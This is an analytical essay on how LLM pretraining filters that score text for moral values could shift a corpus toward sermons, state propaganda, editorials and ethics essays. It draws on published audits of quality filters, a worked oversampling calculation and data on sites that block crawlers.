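Commercial models' answers are consistent with this. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions without knowing each answer's original language, and rated the Chinese-language answer more favorable 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favorably models answered about its government in the country's main language relative to English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* acknowledges that none of its studies could prove the claim alone, but argues that together they make a strong case.

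### Would state media pass a value rubric?

Nobody appears to have scored state media with a value rubric, so any estimate of how it would score has to rest on the texts themselves. Not all of them are stern. *The softening of Chinese digital propaganda*, which examines the *People's Daily* account on Weibo, describes a shift on social media from lecturing readers to managing their emotions. Editors on Weibo compete with other accounts for attention, so they have a reason to publish stories that people enjoy.

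The pandemic brought both styles together. According to *Curating and Exhibiting for the Pandemic*, Chinese state media described the virus as a national enemy that people should fight with any form of sacrifice, and praised frontline workers in order to promote an image of great leadership. A search for one military phrase about blocking the epidemic returned 10,659 results on the site of the *People's Daily* and 19,555 on that of the state broadcaster. An invented article in this style might read:

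> Nurse Lin has slept at the hospital for nineteen nights. She gives her own dinner to patients who have nobody with them. Moved by her example and by the care of our leaders, 3,000 volunteers have come forward. "We are one family," she says.

A word count might give this passage a moderate score, mostly for care and loyalty. More worryingly, it would also score well on the conduct rubric, because readers who copied the nurse would be feeding sick people. She has behaved well, and every sentence could be true. The article may be propaganda because of what the writer left out, such as why one nurse had to stay for nineteen nights, or the doctor who lost his job for asking. An LLM judge that reads only the article has no information about the doctor.

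State propaganda that gently praises duty and harmony would probably pass a value filter more easily than a manifesto that calls for killing people. The filter's rubric might list duty and harmony by name, and an article that praises them seldom threatens anybody. The manifesto would probably fail the rubric, and a safety filter might already have removed it.

Much state media would still score low, because many articles report on meetings and production targets and contain little about anyone's conduct. A rubric that rewards honesty or independent judgment might also penalize empty praise for leaders, and a capable judge could recognize official slogans. But a judge with the bias that Waight and colleagues found could be more lenient toward such articles when it works in Chinese. Developers could check for this by scoring the same article in Chinese and in translation.

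The number of documents matters as well as the pass rate. If a filter kept only one in ten of the 3.1 million matching documents, 310,000 would remain, presumably far more than all the violent manifestos on the web. CulturaX is public, so a researcher could measure the real pass rate by scoring the matching documents. Scoring other Chinese pages about the same leaders and events would help show whether the filter favored the official wording or just certain topics.

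## Sermons and religious teaching

Sermons are harder for a value filter to classify than insults or manifestos, because much of what preachers say is good advice. Most sermons are polite and fluent, so toxicity and quality filters are unlikely to remove them. Sermons also discuss right and wrong openly, and they usually urge listeners to improve their own conduct rather than condemning someone else, as an outraged post does. A rubric that rewards text for encouraging people to be good would therefore give a sermon a very high score.

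But preachers also lead worship and teach what their own church believes. A sermon may go from unpaid debts to the nature of the Trinity in a minute or two, and a filter that scores whole documents gives both passages the same score.

### Four kinds of content

Sermons and religious teaching include four kinds of content worth separating. Practical exhortation tells listeners how to behave. Pastoral comfort consoles people who are grieving, ill or ashamed. Doctrine is what the religion teaches about God, salvation or the afterlife. Condemnation of outsiders calls people of another faith, or of none, wicked or dangerous.

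The table has an invented 20-word example of each. Its moral density column counts words that are moral in their ordinary sense. As before, the conduct score runs from −2 to +2 and rates how copying the behavior would affect other people.

| Kind | Example | Moral density | Conduct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical exhortation | It is a sin to hold back wages. If a man worked for you, pay him before he goes home. | 5% | +2 |
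| Pastoral comfort | You stayed with her until the end. God is near you tonight, even if you are too tired to pray. | 0% | +1 |
| Doctrine | We are justified by faith. Christ's righteousness is counted as ours, and through it the guilty stand holy before God. | 20% | 0 |
| Condemnation of outsiders | We respect our neighbors at the temple, but their worship is impure. A faithful, decent family keeps its children away. | 20% | −1 |

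A count of moral words would rank the doctrine and the condemnation highest. The doctrine scores high because it contains *justified*, *righteousness*, *guilty* and *holy*, but it doesn't tell anybody how to treat other people. In Protestant theology, "justified" means that God accepts a sinner, not that somebody had a good reason for an action. A large LLM judge would distinguish these meanings, but a small classifier could easily misclassify the doctrine as a discussion of fairness.

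The doctrine's conduct score is 0 because readers have to work out for themselves what it implies about how to act. Believers might object to this score. Somebody who thinks that God forgives the guilty may treat a thief more gently, and the belief that God made every person in his image has led many people to defend strangers. But Christians have drawn very different conclusions from the same doctrines, and a rubric about conduct offers no way to decide which conclusions are right.

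The condemnation is the most worrying of the four because it is courteous. It contains no slur or threat, and a judge looking for respect and faithfulness would find both words in it. Yet it urges parents to shun children because of where the children's families worship. To catch this reliably, a rubric would need a specific criterion for how a text treats people outside the faith.

The comfort could have the opposite problem, because it contains no moral words or instructions. A judge that looks only for good advice might give it 0, even though it describes somebody who stayed with a dying woman. A filter that relied on this judge would throw out some of the kindest religious writing.

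These examples separate the four kinds for clarity. Real preachers mix them, and much practical exhortation is full of moral words, so the table can't show which kind a filter would favor on real pages.

### Counting moral words in sermons

The research behind the Moral Foundations Dictionary also included a study of sermons. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies that used several methods. Liberals consistently endorsed and used care and fairness more than loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives drew on all five more equally.

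For the sermon study, the researchers compared two US denominations: the Unitarian Universalists, who have no fixed creed, and the Southern Baptists, who are evangelical Protestants. According to *Moral Foundations of Unitarian Sermons* (2009), a blog post by a Unitarian lay preacher, they chose these two because earlier research had found them to be the most liberal and the most conservative. They used a program to count the words for each moral foundation. As predicted, the Unitarian preachers praised fairness, equality and care.

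If Southern Baptist preachers spread their moral words more evenly across different values than Unitarian preachers do, the choice of values in a rubric could favor one denomination, just as it could favor one party's campaign tweets. A rubric that listed only care and fairness would favor Unitarian sermons.

The study is a limited guide to filtering. It compared two extremes, so it offers little evidence about the Catholics, Methodists and others in between. Word counts also miss what preachers mean, and according to the blog post, some words changed meaning in context. In "You do not have to obey anyone who tells you to hate", the dictionary counts "obey" as a word for authority, even though the speaker is telling people to resist. Most importantly, the study compared sermons only with other sermons, so it can't show whether they contain more moral language than news reports or recipes.

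A larger and newer study, *Natural Language Analyses Reveal Religious Niches in 24,479 American Sermons*, suggests that denomination is at best a rough guide to a church's sermons. The study covers 4,925 Christian churches in six denominations. The sermons' topics, moral foundations, personal values and emotional tone varied mostly between individual churches, less between denominations and hardly at all between counties. So a developer who balanced a corpus by denomination could still end up with an unusual set of churches.

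Preachers can also draw different moral messages from the same scripture. *The influence of prevailing regional political narratives* compares 58 sermons on the same biblical texts, all from one denomination, from 28 liberal and 30 conservative counties. The sermons from conservative counties contained more moral intuitions overall, especially loyalty to the group. The larger study found almost no variation between counties, so this difference may not hold widely. If it does, a filter that counted moral content would favor preachers in conservative counties even when all the preachers were explaining the same passage.

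A sermon can also carry a contested political view. Dolan (2025), in *Sermons at large evangelical church tend to justify economic inequality, study finds*, describes research on a fast-growing megachurch in the American Midwest, where pastors used sermons to justify economic inequality even when discussing Bible passages that could challenge it. This is one church, and preachers elsewhere draw the opposite lesson from the same passages. A judge could score both kinds of sermon highly for moral seriousness, and the developer would not know which position had entered the corpus more often.

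Sermons seem very likely to be denser in moral language than other genres, but none of these studies measured this directly. The closest evidence is Kennedy and colleagues' comparison, in which the King James Bible scored above both Nazi propaganda and Wikipedia, but its 1611 English differs from the language of modern sermons.

Sermons can also be expected to score high because of how researchers define purity. Trager and colleagues told their annotators to count sanctity as a virtue of purity and sin as a vice, so much religious language is purity language by definition. Purity was also one of the rarer labels in their Reddit comments. A developer who wanted equal amounts of text for all five moral foundations would struggle to find enough about purity in ordinary conversation, and preaching would be an obvious source.

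### What churches post online

Pew Research Center's *The Digital Pulpit* (2019) is the broadest description of what US preachers say online. A program searched the websites of 38,630 churches listed on Google Maps for sermons delivered between April 7 and June 1, 2019. It found 49,719 sermons from 6,431 churches.

The median sermon was 37 minutes long, or 5,502 words. Catholic sermons were the shortest, with a median of 14 minutes, and those in historically Black Protestant churches were the longest, at 54 minutes. This matters for filters that split documents into chunks. If three words make about four tokens, the median sermon fills roughly 14 chunks of 512 tokens. Suppose that 13 of them contain decent advice and score +1, while the preacher spends the remaining one condemning another religion and scores −2. The average would be

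(13 × 1 − 2) / 14 ≈ 0.79,

which is nearly as high as if the condemnation weren't there. The filter would keep the sermon, and the model would train on all of it.

It is harder to tell how often preachers condemn anybody. Pew looked for phrases unusually common in each Christian tradition, and the most distinctive one for evangelical churches was "eternal hell", including variants such as "eternity in hell". Yet only about one in ten evangelical churches used it during the eight weeks studied, while 99% used the word "love". This is some evidence against the stereotype that preachers talk mainly about damnation.

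It is weak evidence, though, because a preacher can describe damnation in many other words, and eight weeks of sermons will contain almost any common word at least once. The most widespread terms were "say", "people" and "come". "Love" also counts when a preacher says "I love this hymn". Pew Research Center measured how many churches used a word, not how often they used it, so its figures don't show how much of a sermon is moral language.

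Some of the distinctive phrases could mislead a classifier. In 34% of historically Black Protestant churches, a preacher used some form of "tell your neighbor", compared with 5% of other churches. Preachers typically say this to get people to repeat a line to whoever is sitting next to them. A classifier that had learned to treat "neighbor" as a sign of concern for others would still score their sermons higher for using the phrase.

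Pew warns against treating the sermons as typical. The churches tended to be larger and more urban than US congregations in general, and the period included Easter. Some recordings contained hymns and prayers. The researchers searched for the word "church", so the collection leaves out nearly all synagogues, mosques and temples.

The sermons' file format may be the most important detail for pretraining. At most 6% were posted as text, and Pew had to transcribe the rest from audio or video. A crawler that collects only web pages would miss most of these sermons. Developers who transcribe recordings could add a lot of preaching to their corpora, since the sermons from these eight weeks alone total about 270 million words at the median length.

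### Religious text in web corpora

The web contains a lot of religious text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a small classifier, trained on labels from a large Llama model, to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics. The religion category, which includes spirituality, made up 4.8% of the corpus, or about 9.6 billion tokens. Its share was larger than that of science and technology (4.1%) but smaller than that of politics (7.9%). Two widely used quality filters raise religion's share further, although neither looks for values.

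This figure covers much more than preaching. A page about the papacy's finances or a quarrel between bishops could count as religion, while a sermon about marriage might count as social life. Wettig and colleagues also sorted pages into 24 formats, but none is specifically for sermons. A transcribed sermon would probably fall under audio transcripts, along with podcasts and court hearings, and a written one might count as a personal blog. So nobody can work out the share of sermons from these labels.

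The labels also put all religions in one category. In English web text, Christian pages probably far outnumber Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist ones, because most English-speaking countries have long had Christian majorities. Measuring this imbalance would require splitting the category by faith and language. Pew's collection can't be used for this because it was designed to include only Christian material in English.

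It is also unclear which sites supply most of the religious text. About 18,500 web domains in the corpus had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer. Most church websites are presumably among the smaller domains. If they supply much of the text, a developer couldn't correct an imbalance just by changing how much text comes from a few large sites.

A corpus's text about a religion may also come largely from people outside it. *The Pile* (2021), which documents an earlier open training corpus, reports that "radical" often appeared near "muslim" and "rational" near "atheist". Text around "Jew" had the lowest average sentiment of the terms tested, perhaps because people have used the word as an insult. Nearby words don't always describe the group, since "religious" also often appeared near "atheist". Still, a developer who saw many pages mentioning Muslims could not assume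 that Muslims had written them or that the pages explained Islamic ethics well.

### Examples written by Islamic scholars

Developers can also commission religious teaching instead of scraping it. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) worked with seven experts in fields such as Islamic law, theology and philosophy, who spent about a year turning an ethical framework into training examples in Arabic and English. These examples are for assistant training, not for pretraining, where a filtered web corpus would be used.

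The experts put each question to three language models and kept it only if at least one answer was unacceptable by the framework's standards. Then they wrote a better answer, edited a model's answer or adapted outside sources. This produced 2,782 answers to 2,546 different questions. About 42% of the questions concerned theology and religion, and the rest covered subjects such as politics, medicine, women's rights and finance. The experts also paired good answers with rejected ones to make 5,386 comparisons from which a model could learn preferences.

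Under the framework, an answer should do more than quote the Qur'an. It should separate facts from moral judgments, avoid inflammatory language, leave a choice open where the tradition does, and say whether a view has broad consensus, majority support or only minority support. Islamic scholars disagree, for example, on whether Muslims may listen to music. A preacher who thinks it is forbidden can simply say so in a sermon, and a crawler would collect that sermon without other scholars' replies. An expert writing for this dataset would have to mention the disagreement.

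Writing the material deliberately also lets people decide when religion is relevant. The framework doesn't require an Islamic angle on every question, and the experts faulted models that added one unnecessarily or spoke as if they were believers. Sermons don't teach a model to avoid these mistakes, because preachers speak as believers to people who came to hear about religion.

Sencar and colleagues tested the data by adding it to the roughly three million examples they used to train a small Gemma model, so the new answers made up about 0.1% of the total. Three senior scholars, who did not know which model was which, then compared this model's responses to 150 new questions with those of a model trained without the new data. They preferred the model trained on the experts' answers in 51.3% of judgments and the other in 14.4%, and called the rest ties or joint failures. Adding the preference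 comparisons brought no statistically significant further gain. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

A small amount of carefully written text seems to have changed the model's behavior, but the test favored the new data in some ways. The three scholars had helped to develop the framework and had written the test questions. The new model's answers averaged 340 words, against 152 for the original model, and longer answers won more often, although some of the extra length was context that the framework calls for. The scholars agreed on individual questions only slightly more often than chance, though all three preferred the new model overall. Sencar and colleagues did not train a model on scraped sermons for comparison, so the experiment can't show that commissioned answers work better than sermons.

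Commissioned data reflects its writers' views too. One team wrote about 100 questions on the history and ideas of Zionism, which another group of Islamic scholars might not have done. The reviewers dropped a few questions they couldn't agree on, so some of the hardest disagreements are missing. The experts also copied nearly a fifth of the answers word for word from language models, after checking them. But the researchers describe these choices openly, so critics can object to specific ones, whereas a developer who scrapes millions of religious pages may not know which traditions are in them.

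Writing examples by hand is far too slow to supply a pretraining corpus. Seven people wrote fewer than 3,000 answers in a year, while the religious pages in Wettig and colleagues' corpus contain billions of tokens. Developers will still have to decide what to do with the religious text they already have.

### Why religious text belongs in the corpus

Removing religious text would be a bad solution, because a model could learn a lot from some of it. People have done much of their moral thinking in religious terms, and religious writing contains many examples of charity. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a traveler from a group that the original audience looked down on finds a man whom robbers have left half dead. The traveler bandages the man's wounds, takes him to an inn and pays the innkeeper to look after him. The story shows good conduct mostly through these actions. The Talmud, a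 central text of Jewish law, preserves the arguments of rabbis who lost as well as those who won.

Some people think religion is already underrepresented in AI. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) quotes the Reverend John Paul Kimes of the University of Notre Dame, who says excluding religious voices impoverishes humanity. David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, says AI systems encourage users to talk about their problems with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with a pastor, rabbi or imam. That is a serious omission for somebody who trusts their imam more than anyone else.

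This also complicates the worry about sermons, because an assistant pretrained on religious text evidently won't necessarily talk about religion. Later training may suppress the subject. Axios notes that more religion in answers could feel like proselytizing, but never mentioning it could make secularism the default. The researchers Axios covers want models to recognize when religion is relevant, which is close to what the Islamic scholars asked for.

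There is nothing wrong with an English corpus containing a lot of Christianity if that is what English speakers have written. It becomes a problem if a value filter doubles the share of one tradition's preaching because its vocabulary matches the rubric, and keeps doctrine and polite condemnation along with the practical advice. The developer would then have given that tradition more influence without deciding that it deserved it. A rubric that marked down every mention of God would have the same fault in the other direction, and it would exclude the sermon that tells an employer to pay his workers before they go home.

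## How a threshold changes the mix of genres

A value filter could double the share of sermons in a corpus even if sermons score only moderately higher than other text, because a moderate difference in scores makes a large difference in the proportion of each genre that passes a high cutoff.

The oversampling ratio measures the result. It is a genre's share of the selected text divided by its share of the text before selection. For a genre *g* and a threshold *t*,

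*R*(*g*) = P(*g* | score > *t*) / P(*g*) = P(score > *t* | *g*) / P(score > *t*).

The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule. The second is easier to use because it requires only the pass rates of the genre and of all documents. If 30% of sermons pass and 10% of all documents do, the ratio is 3, and a corpus that was 1% sermons becomes 3% sermons. If the ratio is 1, the genre's share stays the same.

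### A moderate advantage and a high cutoff

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 5% of documents are dense in moral language and the other 95% are ordinary. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. Measured in standard deviations, the average score is 0 for the ordinary documents and 1 for those dense in moral language.

With a threshold of 2, an ordinary document has to score two standard deviations above its group's average, and 2.28% do. A dense document has to score only one above its own group's average, and 15.87% do. The filter therefore keeps

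0.05 × 0.1587 + 0.95 × 0.0228 = 0.0079 + 0.0217 = 0.0296,

or about 3.0% of all documents. The dense ones make up 0.0079 / 0.0296 ≈ 27% of what it keeps, up from 5%. The same steps give the other rows:

| Threshold | Dense documents kept | Ordinary documents kept | All documents kept | Dense share of kept text | Oversampling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15.9% | 17.6% | 14% | 2.8 |
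| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 27% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.24% | 47% | 9.4 |

A higher threshold makes the imbalance worse because a bell curve thins out faster the further it gets from its center, and ordinary documents center on a lower score than dense ones. The share of dense documents at a score of *s* is *e*<sup>*s* − 1/2</sup> times the share of ordinary documents at that score. This ratio is about 1.6 at a score of 1, 4.5 at 2 and 12 at 3. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes 94% of the ordinary documents that passed at 2, but only 86% of the dense ones.

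Developers might use thresholds in this range. The educational filter in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. If the filter in the example kept the same share, the dense genre would make up about 19% of the selected text. A developer looking for real moral judgment might well set a stricter cutoff, because good judgment is probably rarer on the web than educational pages.

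The example shows how the imbalance can arise but not how large it would be, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the dense genre's advantage were a quarter of a standard deviation instead of a whole one, its share at a threshold of 2 would be about 8.5% instead of 27%. The spread of scores matters even more. If the genre kept the full advantage but its scores varied only half as much, because its writers all sound alike, 2.3% of both groups would pass a threshold of 2, and at a threshold of 3 the genre would almost disappear. So if sermons score consistently well but rarely very high, a strict filter might undersample them.

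A ratio above 1 can also be appropriate, because a good value filter should oversample honest accounts of people helping each other. It is a problem when a genre gains because of its vocabulary, and you can't tell the two cases apart from the ratio alone.

### What existing filters do

None of the filters that researchers have audited this way was built to score values. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* lists educational value, writing style, expertise, professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness among the properties that LLMs rate for pretraining filters, but it doesn't list morality. The audits can therefore show that a filter changes the mix of genres without anybody intending it, but not what a value filter would do.

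In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites. Six of the filters judge quality and four detect whether a page is in English. The researchers sorted the sites into 50 topics using their "about" pages, named each topic after its most typical words, and then ran the filters on another page from each site.

If a filter keeps the top 10% of all pages and doesn't favor a topic, it should keep 10% of that topic's pages. A filter that scored pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia kept 19% of the pages from sites in the "god, church" topic. Another, which used a program called fastText to score how likely each page was to be in English, kept 21%. The topic's share of pages rose from 1.7% before filtering to 3.3% with the first filter and 3.6% with the second, which gives oversampling ratios of about 1.9 and 2.1.

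Church websites probably gained because they contain ordinary sentences, which shop websites often lack, rather than because of their religious content. Lucy and colleagues found that pages with low English scores often list product names or specifications. The Wikipedia score also kept 24% of pages from sites about law, and the English score kept 22% from a topic called "blog, like". Among people who described themselves on their sites, the English score kept 32% of pages by those who used the word "Christian", and 29% both by youth pastors and by those who called themselves "mummy".

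The gain for religious sites also depended on how a filter used Wikipedia as its standard for good writing. The Wikipedia score measures how well a simple statistical model of Wikipedia predicts a page. When the researchers instead trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia from other web text, "god, church" was no longer among the ten topics it kept most often. The pages came from anywhere on a site, so the church pages could include both sermons and parking notices.

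The most useful measurements for this question come from Wettig and colleagues, who treat a quality filter as a hidden change to the mix of topics and formats in a corpus. They applied two filters separately to 200 billion tokens of web text and kept about 30 billion with each. One filter was FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and the other was DCLM-fasttext, which selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives each category's share of the text, with the oversampling ratio in parentheses.

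| Category | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% (1.7) | 5.7% (1.2) |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% (1.1) | 12.4% (1.6) |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% (0.7) | 3.3% (1.1) |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% (0.3) | 4.4% (0.9) |
| Nonfiction writing, including editorials and essays | 6.6% | 13.7% (2.1) | 11.0% (1.7) |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
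| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% (0.7) | 26.0% (1.1) |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% (0.7) | 3.9% (0.4) |

Both filters increased the shares of religion, politics and nonfiction writing. FineWeb-Edu roughly halved the share of comment sections, where much outrage would appear, while DCLM-fasttext raised it by half.

Before filtering, the corpus contained as much text about social life as about religion. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 25% of the religious text but only 4% of the text about social life. The social life topic covers family, friends, relationships and community, so it might well include an account of somebody carrying in coal for a neighbor. Removing most of this text is reasonable for a filter meant to find lessons for schoolchildren, but a developer who applied a value filter afterward would have much less everyday conduct to choose from.

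Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of a filter's benefit comes from the change in mix. They trained models with about a billion parameters and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. A model trained on the starting corpus scored 51.6%, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 54.2%. They also drew pages at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu's selection. The model trained on these pages scored 53.8%, which recovered 84% of the gain. The same procedure recovered only 35% of the gain from DCLM-fasttext.

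So FineWeb-Edu improved these scores mostly by favoring certain kinds of page, not by finding the best pages of each kind. If a value filter worked the same way, a developer might think it had selected good examples when it had mainly increased the share of sermons and editorials. DCLM-fasttext shows that a filter doesn't have to work this way. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, though, so the 84% isn't direct evidence about values.

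FineWeb-Edu's classifier also changed the text within each category. A model trained on its selection was clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text than the model trained on random pages in the same mix of categories. So the religious pages the classifier kept may differ from those it dropped, perhaps with more history of religion and fewer sermons, but the categories are too broad to tell.

To see how the topics differed, Penedo and colleagues grouped 50,000 samples each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by similarity and compared the sizes of the groups. A group labeled "History, Culture, Politics" was larger in FineWeb-Edu, while "Business, Finance, Law" and "Entertainment, Film, Theater" were smaller. Their instructions to the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mention coherence, school curricula and exercises, but no specific subjects. They chose the cutoff, 3 points out of 5, by comparing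 the benchmark scores of models trained with different cutoffs, so nobody had to decide how much politics or religion the corpus should contain.

Benchmarks could also encourage developers to keep opinionated text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models on one genre at a time, each for 100 billion tokens. The model trained on opinion came fourth on benchmarks, ahead of those trained on general narrative and on news. Adding opinion to instructions and descriptions improved scores further. The opinion category groups religious sermons with reviews and opinion blogs, so the benefit may come entirely from the reviews, but a developer who follows the benchmark scores has no reason to separate the sermons from the reviews.

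### What a stack of filters leaves behind

A value filter would rarely be used alone. Penedo and colleagues describe how the makers of several earlier corpora filtered out offensive text. C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a "bad words" list. Dolma's makers used rules and a classifier to filter toxic text, and the makers of MassiveText, the training corpus for the model Gopher, used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit pages.

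When a developer applies filters one after another, their oversampling ratios multiply, as long as each ratio describes the text that the previous filters left:

*R*<sub>total</sub> = *R*<sub>quality</sub> × *R*<sub>safety</sub> × *R*<sub>value</sub>.

Suppose a quality filter multiplies sermons' share of the text by 1.7, a safety filter by 1.05 (because it removes other text) and a value filter by 3. Together they multiply it by about 5.4. If the factors for violent manifestos are 1.2, 0.05 and 2, their share falls to 12% of what it was, even though the value filter alone would double it. A real value filter might raise a genre's share by less than it would on the unfiltered web, because an earlier filter may already have favored the same fluent prose.

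Toxicity and safety filters remove the most obviously bad text that a value filter selects, but civil polemic, sermons and gentle state propaganda can still gain a larger share of the corpus with every filter. A developer who checked the selected corpus only for slurs and threats would find very few and might conclude that the value filter had worked.

Quality filters may also remove some hateful text, along with much other text. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted posts from Gab, 4chan and a group of antifeminist forums less accurately than one trained on FineWeb, which suggests that the educational filter had removed similar text. The FineWeb-Edu model also did worse on ordinary Reddit threads, and much worse on tweets by African Americans. The filter seems to remove informal writing in general, whether or not it is hateful. If so, a rude comment defending a victim would be more likely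 to be removed than a polite column blaming her.

Some developers add a separate filter for propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual European model, describes extra filtering of Russian text to deal with state propaganda. The developers note that Latvia's media regulator has restricted domains linked to Russian state-controlled media. They also filter Russian web text by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights and a crawler will mostly find the permitted view. This approach uses information about who published a text and under what laws, which a score based on the text alone leaves out.

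However, a list of blocked domains will miss copies of state media articles on other sites. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, checked the web address of each page in FineWeb and its multilingual successor against a list of state media outlets. Those outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues searched another corpus for state media's wording on any site and found it in 1.64% of the Chinese documents. The comparison is rough because the corpora and methods differ, but it suggests that most official wording in Chinese reaches training data through other people's websites.

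### Sites that keep crawlers out

The mix of genres can also change before any filter runs, because a website's owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file.

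They collected these files from 3,668 news outlets that a media-rating site had classified. OpenAI's training crawler was blocked by 58% of the politically neutral outlets, 19.6% of the left-leaning ones and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones. It was also blocked by 55.4% of the outlets that the site rated high for factual reporting, but only 3.7% of those it rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar gap using other lists of sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of reputable news sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

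Text from partisan sites has meanwhile become more common in FineWeb. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call a site hyperpartisan if registered Democrats or Republicans shared it on Twitter far more often than the other side did. Such sites supplied 27.7% of the tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025, presumably counting only text from sites whose audience was known. Elsewhere they report much larger increases, of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, between the years before and after 2023. All these figures show an increase, but its size is uncertain, and they don't claim that blocking caused it.

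"Hyperpartisan" here describes a site's audience, not its tone. Word pairs typical of the left-leaning sites included "grants" with "NIH" and "student" with "Yale", so these sites may include universities. Pairs typical of the right-leaning sites included "Jesus" with "God" and "faith" with "God". Some of the growth in partisan text could therefore be growth in academic and religious text.

The effect of blocking is clearer for state media. Li, Haider and colleagues found that state-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in FineWeb in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC supplied the rest. Over the same period, state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages. Multiplying these figures gives a small rise for controlled outlets, from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all pages, and a fall for independent ones from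 about 0.22% to 0.01%. The controlled outlets' share of state media therefore grew mainly because most of the independent broadcasters' pages disappeared. The researchers attribute the sharp change since 2024 to publishers that opted out of crawling.

They applied the 2025 classification to every year, even though the American agency that runs Voice of America was reclassified from independent to controlled only in 2025. With the 2022 classification, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

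In some smaller languages, state media is a large part of the web. It supplies 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and nearly 60% of that state media comes from controlled outlets in both languages. A value filter that mildly favored official praise for duty would do far more damage there than in English. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda, since state media supplies 7.7% of Norwegian Nynorsk pages and all of it comes from independent outlets.

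An audit that compares a corpus before and after scoring would miss these changes, because the "before" sample already contains them. Quality scores don't reveal them either. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier on samples from each FineWeb release and found that the share of text that met its threshold had risen slightly, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Large companies can make up for some of the loss by paying for access, but developers who rely on free corpora can't. The *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde*, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while blocking others.

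### Which genres would gain most

The ranking below is inferred from this evidence, since nobody has measured these ratios for a value filter. It assumes that the developer uses a prompt of a line or two to have an LLM judge identify text that expresses good values, trains a small classifier on the judge's answers, and applies the classifier after ordinary quality and safety filters. It also assumes that moral words influence the scores, as they seem to for some LLM judges. The order could be very different if the judge used a carefully tested rubric about conduct.

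| Genre | Expected ratio | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sermons and religious teaching | Well above 1 | Open moral instruction; religion gained under both of the filters in the table above | Medium |
| Ethics essays | Well above 1 | Moral terms are their subject; quality filters favor academic writing | Low |
| Editorials and civil polemic | Above 1 | Frequent moralizing in opinion pieces; nonfiction writing gained under both filters | Medium |
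| Advocacy pages | Above 1 | Moral complaints joined to demands, but some quality filters cut organizations' pages | Low |
| State propaganda | Slightly above 1 | Praise of duty and harmony, diluted by dull reports | Low |
| Court reports and crime news | Near 1 | Many words for wrongdoing, little moralizing | Low |
| Outraged posts and comments | Below or above 1 | The two filters moved comment sections in opposite directions | Low |
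| Plain accounts of good conduct | Below 1 | Few moral words; losses in social life and blogs under FineWeb-Edu | Medium |
| Violent manifestos | Far below 1 | Safety filters target threats and calls for violence | Medium to high |

Sermons rank first because several kinds of evidence agree, but confidence is only medium because no study separates them from other religious text. The ratio can count either documents or tokens, and the length of sermons adds to the effect because each one gives a model far more text to learn from than a short post does.

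Ethics essays might even outrank sermons, because a philosopher who discusses whether a lie can be just has to keep repeating words like "lie" and "just". FineWeb-Edu also more than tripled the share of academic writing. Many of these essays are worth keeping because they reason carefully about hard cases. But an essay that argues well for abandoning disabled infants could score as highly as one that argues against it.

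Advocacy pages, such as charity appeals and campaign sites, should score well on a filter that rewards compassion or justice, but quality filters may remove many of them first. Press releases and other news from organizations fell from 3.4% of the corpus to 2.6% under FineWeb-Edu and to 0.6% under DCLM-fasttext. A well-funded campaign that publishes long articles would be more likely to pass than a tenants' group with a one-page appeal for help with the heating.

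The type of scorer matters most for court reports. A dictionary would rank them highly because they name so many wrongs, while a capable evaluator would recognize that most are neutral, as the annotators of *The Moralization Corpus* did. Some court writing does deserve a high score, such as a ruling that shows good judgment by weighing the evidence on both sides.

The share of outraged posts is the hardest to predict because it also depends on the earlier filters. A value filter alone might rank these posts near the top, but after a filter like FineWeb-Edu's, the outrage left in the corpus would come mostly from columnists.

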